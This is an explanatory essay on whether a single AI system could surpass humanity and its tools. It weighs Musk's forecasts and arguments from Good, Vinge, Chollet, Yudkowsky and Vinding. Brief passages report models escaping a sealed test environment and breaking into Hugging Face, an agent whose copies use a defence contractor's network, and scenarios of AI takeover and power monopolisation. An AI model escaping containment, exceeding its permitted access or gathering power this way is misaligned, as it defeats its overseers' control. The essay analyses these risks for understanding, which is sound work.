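# Could one AI system exceed the combined capability of humanity and its tools?

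## The claim to be judged

At the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2026, Elon Musk forecast that artificial intelligence (AI) would be "smarter than all of humanity collectively", "probably by 2030 or 2031". Musk runs the car maker Tesla and SpaceX, which builds both rockets and AI. He said AI might be smarter than any human by the end of 2026, and by 2027 at the latest. According to the Forum's transcript, his interviewer, Larry Fink, the head of the investment firm BlackRock, asked no follow-up question about the forecast and went on to ask who had inspired him.

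Musk gives one date for AI surpassing any single person, however gifted, and another for it surpassing all of humanity. Humanity here means some eight billion people who divide their work among themselves, keep their knowledge in libraries and databases, and use computers, including AI, for a growing part of it. An AI could beat every individual at every task and still get less done than all of them working together. Capability here means what a person, group or system can get done across many kinds of task with the resources it has. One AI system crosses the whole-of-humanity threshold when it has more capability than all people together, including their organisations and whatever tools the comparison includes.

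### How the date has moved

Musk had made similar forecasts before. In April 2024 he told Nicolai Tangen, the head of Norges Bank Investment Management, that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. Marcus (2026), in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*, quotes him as adding that the total amount of AI's "sentient compute" would probably exceed all humans in five years. Morris (2024), in *Elon Musk predicts AI will be smarter than humans by next year*, shortened this to AI being smarter than "every human on earth", which can mean each person separately or everybody together. That October, at an investment summit in Riyadh, Musk said AI would be able to do anything a human can do within a year or two, and what all humans can do combined "probably three years from that point", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024) reported in *Elon Musk says there’s a 10% to 20% chance*.

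Musk returned to the subject several times in 2026. Days before Davos, he said on the podcast *Moonshots* that he was confident AI would exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030, Fortune reported. In June he wrote on X that AI "probably exceeds the sum of all human intelligence in 4 or 5 years". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Elon Musk Predicts AI Will Eclipse Human Intelligence in 5 Years* quotes the post in full, and Ratnam's *Elon Musk says AI could surpass the combined intelligence of humanity* (2026) covered it on 22 June. In July he told *The Economist* that it might happen "in around five years", as quoted in Nairametrics' *Elon Musk says AI could surpass all human intelligence within five years* (2026).

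| Occasion | Beyond any one person | Beyond all people together | Distance to the second date |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2024, Tangen interview | end of 2025 | about 2029 | 5 years |
| October 2024, Riyadh | 2025 or 2026 | 2028 or 2029 | 4 to 5 years |
| January 2026, *Moonshots* | 2026 | by 2030 | 4 years |
| January 2026, Davos | 2026 or 2027 | 2030 or 2031 | 4 to 5 years |
| June 2026, post on X | no date | 2030 or 2031 | 4 to 5 years |
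| July 2026, *The Economist* | no date | about 2031 | 5 years |

Between April 2024 and July 2026, Musk's date for AI exceeding all of humanity moved about two years later, so the predicted wait stayed almost the same. The delay is about one year if the five years in his first forecast are counted from the end of 2025, as AzerNEWS's *Elon Musk predicts humanoid robots will surpass human capabilities* does, which makes the original date about 2030. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Master Every Field By 2028* describes a timeline that "keeps shrinking". That is true compared with 2017, when Musk expected AI to outperform humans at everything between 2030 and 2040, but not for the all-of-humanity date since 2024.

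Musk's own argument makes it odd that his predicted date stays the same distance away. In April 2024 he said that the computing capacity coming online for AI was growing at least tenfold every year, perhaps every six to nine months. Tenfold a year for five years is a factor of 100,000. If that growth had continued and the target had stayed fixed, the wait in July 2026 would have been under three years. Either the growth was slower than he said or he now thinks the target is harder to reach, and he has not explained which. He told the Davos audience that electrical power was the limiting factor and that chip makers might soon produce more chips than anyone could switch on, but he did not connect this with the change of date.

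Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a persistent critic of AI forecasts, thinks that Musk keeps moving his dates back and that most journalists let him. His main evidence is a post of 31 August 2026, in which Musk predicted that AI would be able to do anything digital "at a superhuman level" by the end of 2027. Marcus treats this as the 2024 prediction with a later date. The newer prediction leaves out all work that involves "shaping atoms", but it is similar enough to damage Musk's credibility. Morris adds that Musk missed older predictions of a SpaceX flight to Mars by 2024 and of a Tesla truck that came more than two years late. Musk also sells AI, and The Economist's *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity* calls his optimism a choice that "conveniently serves his own interests". These are good reasons to give his dates little weight, but they have much less bearing on whether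 an AI system could cross the threshold at some point.

### What Musk has not specified

Musk has never said whether "AI" means one system or every system in the world added together. In April 2024 he spoke of a total. At Davos he said only "AI", and *The Economist* paraphrased him as predicting that "artificial-intelligence systems", in the plural, may surpass the sum of human intelligence. The difference is large, because the combined output of a dozen rival companies' machines could exceed humanity's even if no single machine came close. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, also spoke of a total at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He said that much of the world's intellect could be in data centres by the end of 2028, according to Евроком's *Сам Алтман* (2026). People in the industry do recognise the distinction, as in the title of Cheeky Pint's podcast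 interview with Altman, *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence*. An integrated system, unlike a total, is a set of machines and programs that share information and pursue common goals closely enough to count as one actor.

Musk also hasn't said which tools people may keep in the comparison. His June post answered the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who had written that the ceiling on human genius has always been the size of the population "and their access to tools and resources". Musk's reply gave a date but didn't mention tools. Tools matter because a person can do things with a computer that they can't do with a pencil, and by 2026 the tools include AI. If people keep their AI, it makes no sense to compare humanity with all AI combined, because the same machines would be counted on both sides. We can still compare one AI system with all people and their other machines.

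Musk has also measured "smarter" in different ways across versions of the claim, using computing power, the ability to do what all humans can do, and a "sum of human intelligence", for which nobody has a unit. In a later exchange, reported by Free Press Journal, he said that AI would "beat all fields" by the end of 2027 or 2028. That is two to four years before his date for all of humanity, so he apparently thinks being best in every field is easier. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East quotes one user's reply to the June post, which said that the combined intelligence of all mammals perhaps exceeds that of all humans, but that this is "possibly true but meaningless". The reply exposes a weakness in any such sum, because mammals cannot pool what they know, and a large total is of little use when nothing can draw on it as a whole. Jephte Ioudom, the founder of a software consultancy, made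 a different objection, telling Nairametrics that no two human brains are the same. If he is right that the variety matters, counting brains understates what a population can do.

### Ultraintelligence, the Singularity and superintelligence

The best-known early account of a machine that outthinks people compares it with individuals. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones still, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was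 docile enough to tell them how to control it. He thought it more likely than not that somebody would build one in the twentieth century.

Good compared his machine with one person at a time, but it takes a large organisation, with computers to help it, to design a modern computer. A machine could therefore meet his definition and still be a worse designer than the whole chip industry. Ramez Naam and Magnus Vinding argue for a collective threshold for reasons like this.

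The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the explosion its usual name, the singularity. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored, Vinge (1993) described it as a point "where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". He took the word from the mathematician John von Neumann, who had talked of an approaching "singularity" in human history, but Vinge read him as meaning ordinary technical progress. Vinge thought the essential element was intelligence greater than human. He argued that once such intelligence drives progress, progress speeds up, and may produce still more intelligent entities in still less time. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030.

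Vinge listed four routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent by themselves. Large computer networks, together with their users, might "wake up" as one superhuman entity. The link between a person and a computer might become so close that the person counts as superhuman. Or biologists might improve the human brain. Two of these routes make people part of the superhuman entity, which makes it hard to say who has overtaken whom. Vinge also recognized how much tools add to human ability, and in 1993 he already thought that somebody with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get the top score in any written intelligence test.

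Vinge also distinguished two ways of being superhuman. A "weakly" superhuman mind is a human-level mind that runs faster, while a "strongly" superhuman mind is better in kind, though Vinge admitted he could not say precisely how. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at high speed through a thousand years of thinking, would arrive at any human insight. The same doubt applies to proposals to match humanity by running a great many human-level machines.

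Superintelligence is the more common word today. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) as an intellect that "greatly exceeds" humans at cognitive work in "virtually all domains of interest". "Virtually all domains" excludes a chess program, which is superhuman in only one, and "greatly" excludes a narrow win. "Humans" could mean either individuals or the species. Others specify the species. Truthdig's *Sam Altman’s Dangerous Singularity Delusions*, for example, explains artificial superintelligence as AI more "intelligent" than all of humanity combined. People who agree that superintelligence is near may therefore have very different ideas of what would have to happen first.

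### Models, copies and agents

The AI behind products such as ChatGPT is a large language model, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. During training, computers adjust these numbers using vast amounts of text. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026), stress that developers then freeze the numbers, so the model people use does not change while it runs. Making the model itself smarter takes another training run.

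A copy is one running instance of a model. The company that owns the weights can load them onto as many machines as it can pay for, and the copies can then work on different jobs at the same time. They all start with the same knowledge and blind spots, and differ only in the material each is working with.

An agent is a program that runs a model in a loop. In each round, the program gives the model a goal, the model picks a step, such as searching the web or running code, and the program carries it out and returns the result. Riemer and Peter point out that the goal sits outside the model and that the program has to supply it again every round. The number of AIs therefore depends on whether one counts models, copies or agents. A company may have one model, a million copies of it and some other number of agents, and whether these amount to one system depends on how they share information and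 goals.

A floating-point operation is one piece of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that may have a fractional part. AI models consist almost entirely of such arithmetic, so the speed of AI hardware is measured in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. The H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia, does roughly 10^15 of these operations per second when it stores each number in 16 binary digits. A person doing one per second would need about 32 million years to match one second of its work. Because chips differ in speed, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, so a chip that is twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. This unit measures only arithmetic, but every forecast based on hardware, including Ray Kurzweil's well-known calculation for the Singularity, also depends on how much thinking a given amount of arithmetic can produce.

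### The dispute of July 2026

On 25 July 2026 the podcast *Relentless* released an interview in which Altman said, "We're now, like, in the singularity." He added that he had been waiting for it all his life. The remark got a great deal of attention because, a few days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Much of the argument that followed was between people who meant different things by "singularity".

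ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) defined the Singularity as the threshold at which AI can improve itself. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Singularity* added a second condition, that AI must surpass human intelligence. Altman had predicted a year earlier that AI would do so by 2030, so on the stricter definition he would have had to claim that it already had. He uses the term more loosely and sees an exponential curve with no single tipping point, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman thinks AI singularity isn't as ‘terrifying’*. TechRadar's *Sam Altman thinks superintelligence is within our grasp* quotes his June 2025 essay, in which he wrote that "the singularity happens bit by bit". Such a process has no start date, and it is hard to see what observation would prove him wrong.

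Riemer and Peter answered that the term has a precise meaning, which they take from Vinge. It requires that a system repeatedly improve itself and that machine intelligence exceed human intelligence. They found neither in current AI. A model's weights do not change as it runs, and although models help to write code and produce training data, people start and direct the work. They also think comparing human and machine intelligence is meaningless, because there is "no single ladder" for both to climb.

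The second objection is stronger. It applies to any "sum of human intelligence", and anyone who wants to keep the comparison has to replace intelligence with something observable, such as which tasks each side completes. The first objection is weaker because Good's explosion only requires machines to design their successors, and a model with frozen weights can take part in that without altering itself while running. What matters is how much of the design work machines do. Vinge's meaning is also broader than Riemer and Peter suggest, since some of his routes to superhuman intelligence don't need self-improving AI.

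Știrile ProTV's *Sam Altman, CEO OpenAI* reports that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in May that humanity stood in the foothills of the Singularity, while Jensen Huang of Nvidia dismissed such talk as invention. IBTimes UK noted that Musk had made a declaration similar to Altman's in January. That same month, Musk predicted that AI would surpass all of humanity in four or five years. As he uses the term, then, the Singularity begins well before that point.

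Judging Musk's claim requires first choosing a threshold, then defining what counts as one system, which tools people may keep, and what it means for the system to exceed people with those tools. The next step is to compare the computing power on each side and estimate how the abilities of many minds combine. A trial of one system against people with their tools would test that estimate. The remaining question is whether one system could pull ahead of everyone else while they keep improving too.

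## Which threshold the Singularity question needs

People who say that AI will surpass "us" may mean any of three thresholds. The lowest is outdoing every individual, however gifted, at nearly all kinds of task. The next is outdoing everybody working together without tools, and the highest is outdoing everybody working together with their tools and organisations. Good's 1965 definition used the lowest, and many later writers have not said which they mean. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, explains "intelligence explosion" and "singularity" as terms for machine intelligence surpassing human intelligence, which fits all three. A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* thinks this vagueness does real damage, and writes that many people treat "as intelligent as a modern educated human" and "as intelligent as humanity"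 as one idea without realising it.

According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects AI to do everything that any human being can do by 2029, but he puts the Singularity in 2045, when he expects people to have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with their machines. None of the three thresholds describes the 2045 event, because after a merger no separate human side would remain for a machine to surpass.

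The middle threshold is the easiest to put a number on, since a forecaster can estimate the power of one brain and multiply by eight billion, but it is also the least useful. Without tools, people would have no books, ploughs or power stations, and eight billion of them could not feed themselves or do science. If they kept everything except computers, they would have roughly the world of 1930, which no AI will ever have to compete with. An AI could outperform humanity under either condition and still lag far behind the people who design chips and vaccines using computers and other modern tools.

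### The case for counting people with their tools

Ramez Naam, a software engineer and novelist, the philosopher Magnus Vinding and the AI researcher François Chollet have each supplied part of a case for the highest threshold. None of them set it out step by step, but their points fit together like this:

1. People, organisations and machines produce new technology together, and that includes better AI.
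2. Most of what this network can do depends on shared knowledge, tools and the division of labour, and very little of it on any single brain.
3. A machine that surpasses one person has therefore not surpassed what produces progress.
4. A machine can bring about the Singularity only by surpassing what already produces progress.
5. The Singularity question is therefore meaningful only if it concerns a machine that surpasses all people together with their organisations and tools.

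Naam argued for the first premise in 2010, in an essay that Vinding quotes at length in *When Machines Improve Machines*. Naam wrote that greater-than-human intelligences already exist, in the form of people who collaborate, often electronically, using software and huge online stores of knowledge. Together they do things that no unaided individual could. He was answering Singularity enthusiasts, who expect such intelligences to arrive one day and advance science faster than people can. Vinding adds that some steps in this work are already superhuman on their own. Engineers in nearly every field rely on computer programs for calculations and illustrations that no person could produce, and the result so far has been continued growth without an abrupt explosion.

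Others also describe humanity as a collective intelligence. NEXT Conference's *Rethinking intelligence* (2025) calls modern society a superorganism whose intelligence is already collective and "in a sense, superhuman", and the economist DeLong calls humanity an "anthology intelligence", meaning a collective and cumulative one. In *Is It Time to Give Up on the Singularity?*, a debate with the journalist George Dvorsky, Naam went further and described corporations as semi-autonomous superhuman intelligences that work to increase their own abilities. He pointed out that none seems to have gone through a fast takeoff, a sudden rise in capability.

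Naam's comparison with corporations is less informative about AI than he suggests. Someone replying to *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I’m not worried about the singularity* called organisations "highly disanalogous to potential AIs" and noted their severe diminishing returns. A company can't duplicate its best engineer overnight or make its staff think ten times faster, so the fact that companies haven't had an intelligence explosion is weak evidence about machines that could do both. This doesn't affect the first premise, which only concerns who does the work now.

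### Humans and chimpanzees

Vinding supports the second premise by starting from a popular analogy, that AI will be to us what we are to chimpanzees. In *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, Vinding (2020) argues that the analogy gets the human side wrong. Individual humans differ from chimpanzees mainly because they can learn language, are strongly inclined to learn from others, and cooperate well within their group. Chimpanzees do better than people on some tests, such as tests of working memory. In a book quoted in Sotala's *Disjunctive AI scenarios*, Vinding compares a tribe of thirty humans with a tribe of thirty chimpanzees and concludes that the two "rule the Earth about equally little". Neither can read, build a computer or fly to the moon. On this account, a human is special because others can train them to contribute modestly to a society of millions.

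Those individual traits led to two large differences. Humans have symbolic language, which lets them hold and improve theories about things they can't see, and technology that accumulates, so each generation starts with the last one's tools. Vinding calls these zero-to-one differences. Going from no physics to some physics can happen only once, and every later advance improves on something that already exists. He also points out that the big gap opened between early humans and today's humans, over thousands of years of cultural change, rather than when the ancestors of humans and chimpanzees split.

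The anthropologist Joseph Henrich has done much of the research behind this view. Harvard Magazine (2023) reports that he holds the human capacity for culture to be a specialised ability shaped by natural selection, not simply a by-product of intelligence. He also finds that societies do better when they are good at capturing and passing on what earlier generations learned. One participant in the *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* thread summarises cases from his book *The Secret of Our Success* in which people lost capabilities although their brains were as good as before. European explorers died in places where local people lived comfortably, because they lacked local know-how. Some isolated peoples lost the ability to make complicated things such as boats once their numbers fell below a critical size.

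Vinding overstates how equal the two tribes are. According to another comment in the same thread, anatomically modern humans already depended on cooking, grinding and other food preparation that they had to learn from each other. Thirty humans who bring that knowledge with them are well ahead of thirty chimpanzees. No number of chimpanzees has built a civilisation, however long they had. Vinding partly grants this in *Response to a Conversation on “Intelligence”*, where he writes that the brain is a necessary part of our set of tools but insufficient for nearly all our purposes. So the second premise is true of the differences between one educated person and a civilisation, but it doesn't imply that brains hardly matter, because a fairly small difference between brains determined which species could have a civilisation at all.

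### Chollet and Yudkowsky

Chollet, who wrote the widely used neural-network library Keras, made the most direct attack on the idea that one machine could rapidly pull ahead. His 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" argued that intelligence always belongs to a wider system of body, environment, other people and culture. For example, children who grow up in the wild do not develop human intelligence. Scientists who make breakthroughs hand most of the problem to computers, colleagues, notes and mathematical notation, he wrote, and their own thinking may matter little more to the whole than one transistor does to a chip (quoted in Crivello, *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*). He argued that none of the billions of human brains so far has designed an intelligence greater than itself, though civilisation may do so. He then asked whether the resulting superhuman AIs could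 design AI greater than themselves, and answered, "No, no more than any of us can."

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a leading advocate of the intelligence explosion as a serious possibility, answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). His standard test for any argument against superhuman machines is to ask, "Why doesn’t your argument rule out humans?" A chimpanzee also depends on its body, its group and its surroundings, yet humans became far more capable than chimpanzees. He also argues that Einstein's failure to take over the world is poor evidence about a machine with a brain a hundred times larger and ten thousand times faster than other people's, because Einstein's brain was neither.

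This is a good answer to the word "impossibility", but a weaker one to the case for the highest threshold, as Yudkowsky's own example shows. He imagines showing somebody in 1517 the design of an air conditioner. That person could not recognise it as a way to cool a house, because nobody then knew how the pressure and temperature of a gas are related. Yudkowsky uses the story to illustrate a large gap in ability, and says the gap between humans and chimpanzees is similar but much larger. But people in 1517 had the same brains as people in 2017. Five centuries of accumulated knowledge and tools produced the whole difference, as Vinding would expect.

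Yudkowsky's argument from games bears more directly on civilisation as a whole. People built up knowledge of Go over many generations, and no human could have reinvented it alone. AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind, started with no human games, played against itself for three days and reached a level far beyond any human. Yudkowsky infers that Chollet can't rely on a general rule that no single agency gets much further on a problem than civilisation does. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was already an exception to that rule. Yudkowsky says that if there is a special reason why the rule holds for building AI, somebody should state it.

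One possible difficulty in generalizing from Go is that a Go program can try a move, play the game out and learn who won without waiting for anything outside the computer. Somebody designing a chip has to wait for a factory, and somebody testing a new way to train a large model has to wait and pay for the training run. A second difficulty arises if people keep their tools. Anyone who can run a superhuman Go program can play as well as it does by copying its moves. AlphaGo Zero surpassed every Go player who had no tools, but not those who had AlphaGo Zero or something equally good.

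Yudkowsky also disputes how much a crowd adds. In Kasparov versus the World, the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated in an online forum, led by four chess masters. Yudkowsky attributes the result to the slowness of human speech, and concludes that a mind doesn't need a thousand times one brain's processing power to beat a thousand brains. The match shows that simply adding players is inefficient, but it doesn't show that adding people is inefficient at a chip company, where thousands of people do different jobs that the others couldn't do.

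The most important weakness in Chollet's argument is that an AI, unlike a human raised in the jungle, has access to what other people have learned. Vadim Kosoy, commenting on Sotala, points out that a general AI would have all of humanity's accumulated knowledge at its disposal. Language models already have this advantage to some extent. According to another comment in the LessWrong thread, such a model might not have done much in 1950, even if somebody had had the computers and code to train it, because there was no internet for it to learn from. Both comments are probably right. AI depends on civilisation for what it knows, as Chollet says, but it can now take in a great deal of that knowledge in a single training run, which no child can do. Training doesn't, however, give it the factories, the laboratories or the people who run them.

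Chollet had objected that the intelligence explosion story identifies intelligence with individual agents. Yudkowsky replied that he didn't see what the word "individual" added. In his view, it matters little whether a computing fabric is "a hundred agents or a single agency", as long as its outward behaviour is coherent and goal-directed. This seems correct from a competitor's point of view, since a hundred programs that never work against each other are as hard to beat as one program with the same abilities. Yudkowsky therefore allows the machine to be a collective, as humanity is, and the remaining disagreement is about whether machines would combine better than people do. But his argument applies only if the hundred agents are coherent, which a hundred AI systems belonging to rival companies are not.

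In *The intelligence explosion revisited*, Jebari and Lundborg (2018) draw a useful distinction between intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, and "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with technological artefacts. Human intelligence has changed little over recorded history, while techne has grown enormously. They add that techne varies more from person to person than intelligence does, and infer that if machines overtake human techne, they will probably do so over a long period rather than in an explosion. They conclude that human organisations could keep AI under control.

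The distinction is useful because it shows that "beyond one person" is ambiguous too. A machine may surpass a person's intelligence and still fall short of what the same person can do with a laptop. The inference about speed is less secure, because a wide range takes long to cross only if the machine improves slowly. Vinding notes that computers needed more than four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to get from beating a chess novice to beating the world champion. AlphaGo Zero crossed the whole human range at Go in three days, though after years of research. The ranges were roughly comparable in width, but the times differed by a factor of thousands.

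### Whether progress depends on surpassing everyone

The main problem is premise 4, that a machine can bring about the Singularity only by surpassing what already produces progress. Good's feedback loop needs only machines that are good at designing machines, even if they are hopeless at law, nursing and plumbing. The entry *Intelligence explosion* on the AI Alignment Forum defines the explosion as what happens if a machine gets fast, consistent returns from work on improving its own cognitive powers over an extended period. The definition doesn't mention humanity. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, whom Vinding quotes, likewise require only an AI with "a better-than-human capacity for AI design".

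An old version of the argument, which *Against The Singularity* quotes from one of the idea's advocates, shows both the strength and the weakness of this. Suppose that computing speed doubles for every two years of work by the researchers. Then let AIs equal to humans do the research, running on the computers that they improve. Their first doubling takes two years. They now think twice as fast, so the next two years of work take one calendar year, the next six months, the next three months, and so on. The total is

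2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

after which, on paper, speed is infinite.

The argument starts from AIs "equal to humans", but the original two-year doubling took a whole industry, including its suppliers, factories and customers. The AIs together have to match all of that industry's work, not just one engineer's. This is a collective threshold, though a much lower one than all of humanity. The argument also assumes that every step speeds up together. Suppose instead that building and testing a new generation of chips always takes at least three months. The doubling time then stops shrinking after 3.75 years, when speed is 16 times what it was at the start. Every later doubling takes another three months, so at four years speed has increased 32-fold, which is a large but finite increase. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) treats the time each cycle of improvement takes as pivotal,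 and finds that growth towards infinity at a fixed date is harder to achieve than recent models from economics would suggest. It also identifies growth that is faster than exponential but never reaches infinity.

Vinding takes the point about factories much further. He argues that if a million times as many agents suddenly worked on better software, other bottlenecks such as hardware production and energy would soon appear, and progress would again depend on the whole economy. Whether he is right depends on how much of the economy the loop passes through. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, from the research organisation Forethought, distinguishes a loop in AI software alone, a loop that includes the technology for making chips, and a "full-stack" loop that includes the wider industrial base. To speed up the software loop, machines have to outperform people who write AI software, while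 the chip loop requires them to outperform a supply chain that runs through the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands. Only the full-stack loop requires them to outperform anything close to all people with their tools.

Copying is the next problem for the argument. Crivello objects to Chollet that nobody would make only one seed AI, the first machine able to improve on its own design. Its owners could "flip a switch" and have a million more, which is impossible with a really smart human. On this view, it does matter when a machine surpasses one person, because surpassing many people may follow soon afterwards. In a scenario from J. Storrs Hall, whom Sotala quotes, a community of AIs grows from 30,000 human equivalents to about five billion in a decade, or a little more than threefold a year. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* puts the present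 growth in the cognitive labour of AI models at more than twentyfold a year. At that rate, the growth Hall describes would take about four years.

These figures count workers but don't measure how well they would work together. They do show that reaching the lowest threshold can be an early warning for the highest. However, the objection also partly supports Naam and Vinding. Crivello's million copies are powerful because there are a million of them, so he too is comparing one collective with another. Elsewhere in his essay he argues instead that civilisation moves about as fast as its fastest member, since one Einstein or one Newton pushes the frontier forward for everybody. His example of calculus doesn't support this much, because Leibniz worked it out independently of Newton, which suggests that the mathematics of the time had brought it within reach of more than one person.

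The most damaging objection to premise 4 is that progress could speed up without any single system pulling ahead. The computer scientist Boaz Barak agrees with part of Chollet's essay but rejects its claim that scientific progress is linear. He argues that progress has accelerated because scientists use earlier results to make new discoveries. Computer simulations help physicists, for example, and quantum physics helps engineers build computers. He expects people to continue this acceleration with better tools and better understanding. He doesn't expect it to come from a simulated population of geniuses, though he grants that a larger and faster population even of average minds would speed up discovery. Foresight Institute's *The Software of Civilization* similarly observes that when engineers mechanise a skill, they release it as an application or a machine controller, which joins the network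 that civilisation already runs on, rather than saving it for one huge AI system.

*The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010) argues that the Singularity has already happened, in the industrial revolution. Technology grew exponentially and unpredictably, transformed society, and broke old limits of space and time. By the paper's account, the process was over by the end of 1918. Even if this stretches the word "Singularity", the industrial revolution is a clear case of progress speeding up enormously while no single machine, company or country surpassed everybody else combined. Forethought expects a similar acceleration, with a century of technological progress in ten years, and its forecast doesn't require all the AI to be one system.

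People could also lose control of such progress to many machines together. Sotala imagines a digital mind that thinks a thousand times faster than a person. If a human took an hour to do a job for it, the wait would feel like a month and a half, while another digital mind could finish the job in what felt like an hour. Fast minds would therefore mostly hire each other, at least for purely mental work, and would buy from people only what has to be manufactured. Their economy could grow until it had little use for humans, even if no single mind was ever more capable than humanity and its tools. In his debate with Naam, Dvorsky similarly feared an exploding population of expert systems, programs with superhuman skill in particular fields, rather than a single general mind.

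Vinge's Singularity requires superhuman intelligence as well as speed, so the industrial revolution doesn't qualify. Without such intelligence, he wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, we would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". His condition doesn't support premise 4 either, because an entity can meet it without exceeding everybody else put together.

A machine that surpassed everyone also wouldn't necessarily set off the Singularity, although Premise 4 suggests it would. The threshold compares two levels of capability, while acceleration is a change in a rate. A system might surpass the human side and use its resources to guard its position. It might cross the threshold because a war or a collapse had weakened the human side. Or it might work hard on research and meet diminishing returns. Naam mentions NP-hard problems, a large class of computing problems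 on which exponentially more computing power yields roughly linear progress, and drug development, where progress has been slowing exponentially.

Yudkowsky's guesses allow a rough calculation of how much crossing the threshold would speed up progress. In answer to Chollet's claim that brains were never the bottleneck, he imagined AI researchers whose brains ran a thousand times faster, with access to computers but no new laboratory experiments in physics or biology. He supposed that progress in AI might then be only 50 times faster. A thousandfold increase is about ten doublings, so if the shortfall were spread evenly across them, each doubling of research effort would make progress about 1.5 times as fast. One system that exactly matched humanity and its tools and joined their research would double the total effort, and so give one such speedup. This would be welcome but would hardly count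 as a Singularity. The figure is only an illustration, because Yudkowsky didn't propose an even spread and faster thinkers differ from additional ones. But it shows that crossing the threshold can be a modest event in the history of technology, even on the assumptions of someone who expects a great deal from AI.

### Questions that need the highest threshold

Without premise 4, it is too strong to claim that the Singularity question is meaningful only for a system that surpasses everyone. The claim would be too strong even if the premise were true, because a statement about AI surpassing one person can be clear without mattering for the pace of progress. An employer considering replacing a worker, for example, needs to compare the AI with that worker and their usual tools.

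The relevant measures of whether progress will accelerate are how fast research moves, how much of it machines do, and how quickly each round of improvement leads to the next. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* applies this approach to safety. It judges the most extreme takeoff scenarios highly improbable, but finds it credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI models can do in ways that matter for safety. Neither judgement depends on whether one system surpasses humanity.

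Whether people could still follow what was happening is a separate question, and here their tools do count. Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity* describes the Singularity as the moment when technology changes so rapidly that we have no hope of understanding the implications. How rapid that would have to be depends on the tools we have to help us understand. The economist Robin Hanson, quoted by Vinding, doubts that future machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, since a goldfish has no abstract understanding of anything and we have whole sciences of minds. Naam argues that we could learn a good deal about a computer the size of a solar system from physics and game theory. Hanson and Naam are persuasive about general limits but say less about particular inventions. An air conditioner would still have baffled someone in 1517 who understood trade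 and warfare well. But many AI systems together could baffle people just as thoroughly as a single one.

The highest threshold is needed when the question is whether one system could do without everyone else. Hanson's thought experiment *Fund UberTool?* presents this question as a business plan. A company has found a set of tools that improve each other, and it plans to keep improving them in private, selling little more than some minor patents. To judge the plan, an investor has to compare the company with the whole outside economy, rather than with any one person or rival company, because the company must match the rest of the world at making everything it refuses to buy.

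Whether one system could prevail against everyone else depends partly on the same comparison, but the comparison doesn't settle it. Vinding argues, in Sotala's summary, that AIs would need the capability of human society before they could wipe it out, and that the easiest way to get it would be to cooperate with that society. This assumes that society acts together. Kosoy objects that power among people is very unevenly distributed, so an AI might take part in society and gradually monopolise most of the power in it, much as a successful politician does. Such a system could win without surpassing all people and their tools. Surpassing them would make its victory much more likely but wouldn't guarantee it, because the more capable side loses some conflicts.

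Humanity's tools may also help an AI that opposes it. In a conversation between Tobias Baumann and Lukas Gloor, one of them thought that a quick AI takeover becomes more likely as technology advances, because tools amplify the more intelligent side's advantage. Vinding, responding to that conversation, thinks an advanced society is harder to overtake because its members are more capable, an AI has more technology to master before it can get ahead of them, and people know more about what to expect. Both effects are real, and which is larger depends on who can use the best tools and how soon, which can't be determined from the intelligence of a single brain or the size of the population.

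## Defining one system, humanity's tools and "exceed"

Whether one AI system exceeds humanity depends on what counts as part of the system, which tools people keep, and how one measures the two sides. Each choice can reverse the answer even if the machines and the people stay the same.

### What makes many copies one system

*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses a story to show why counting AIs is difficult. In 2030, somebody lets an AI agent speed up their home internet connection. The agent starts seventeen copies of itself. Some of them consult a service that runs on another company's model, while a cluster of small, cheap agents probes the router settings and the home assistant coordinates with them all. Three months later the FBI arrives, because the improved connection has been using a defence contractor's network. The number of AI actors in this story depends on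 what one counts. The first model alone accounts for eighteen actors if each running copy counts, but only one if each model counts. Counting by goals may make all the agents a single actor, although they come from several companies.

Arbel and his co-authors prefer to count systems by their goals, because a legal penalty deters only if it falls on whatever made the decision. Anyone competing with AI has a similar reason, since they need to know which machines will act together. On this view, a million copies of one model serving a million customers are not one system. Two companies might use copies of the same model to negotiate a contract with each other, and those copies would have identical parameters but opposing goals.

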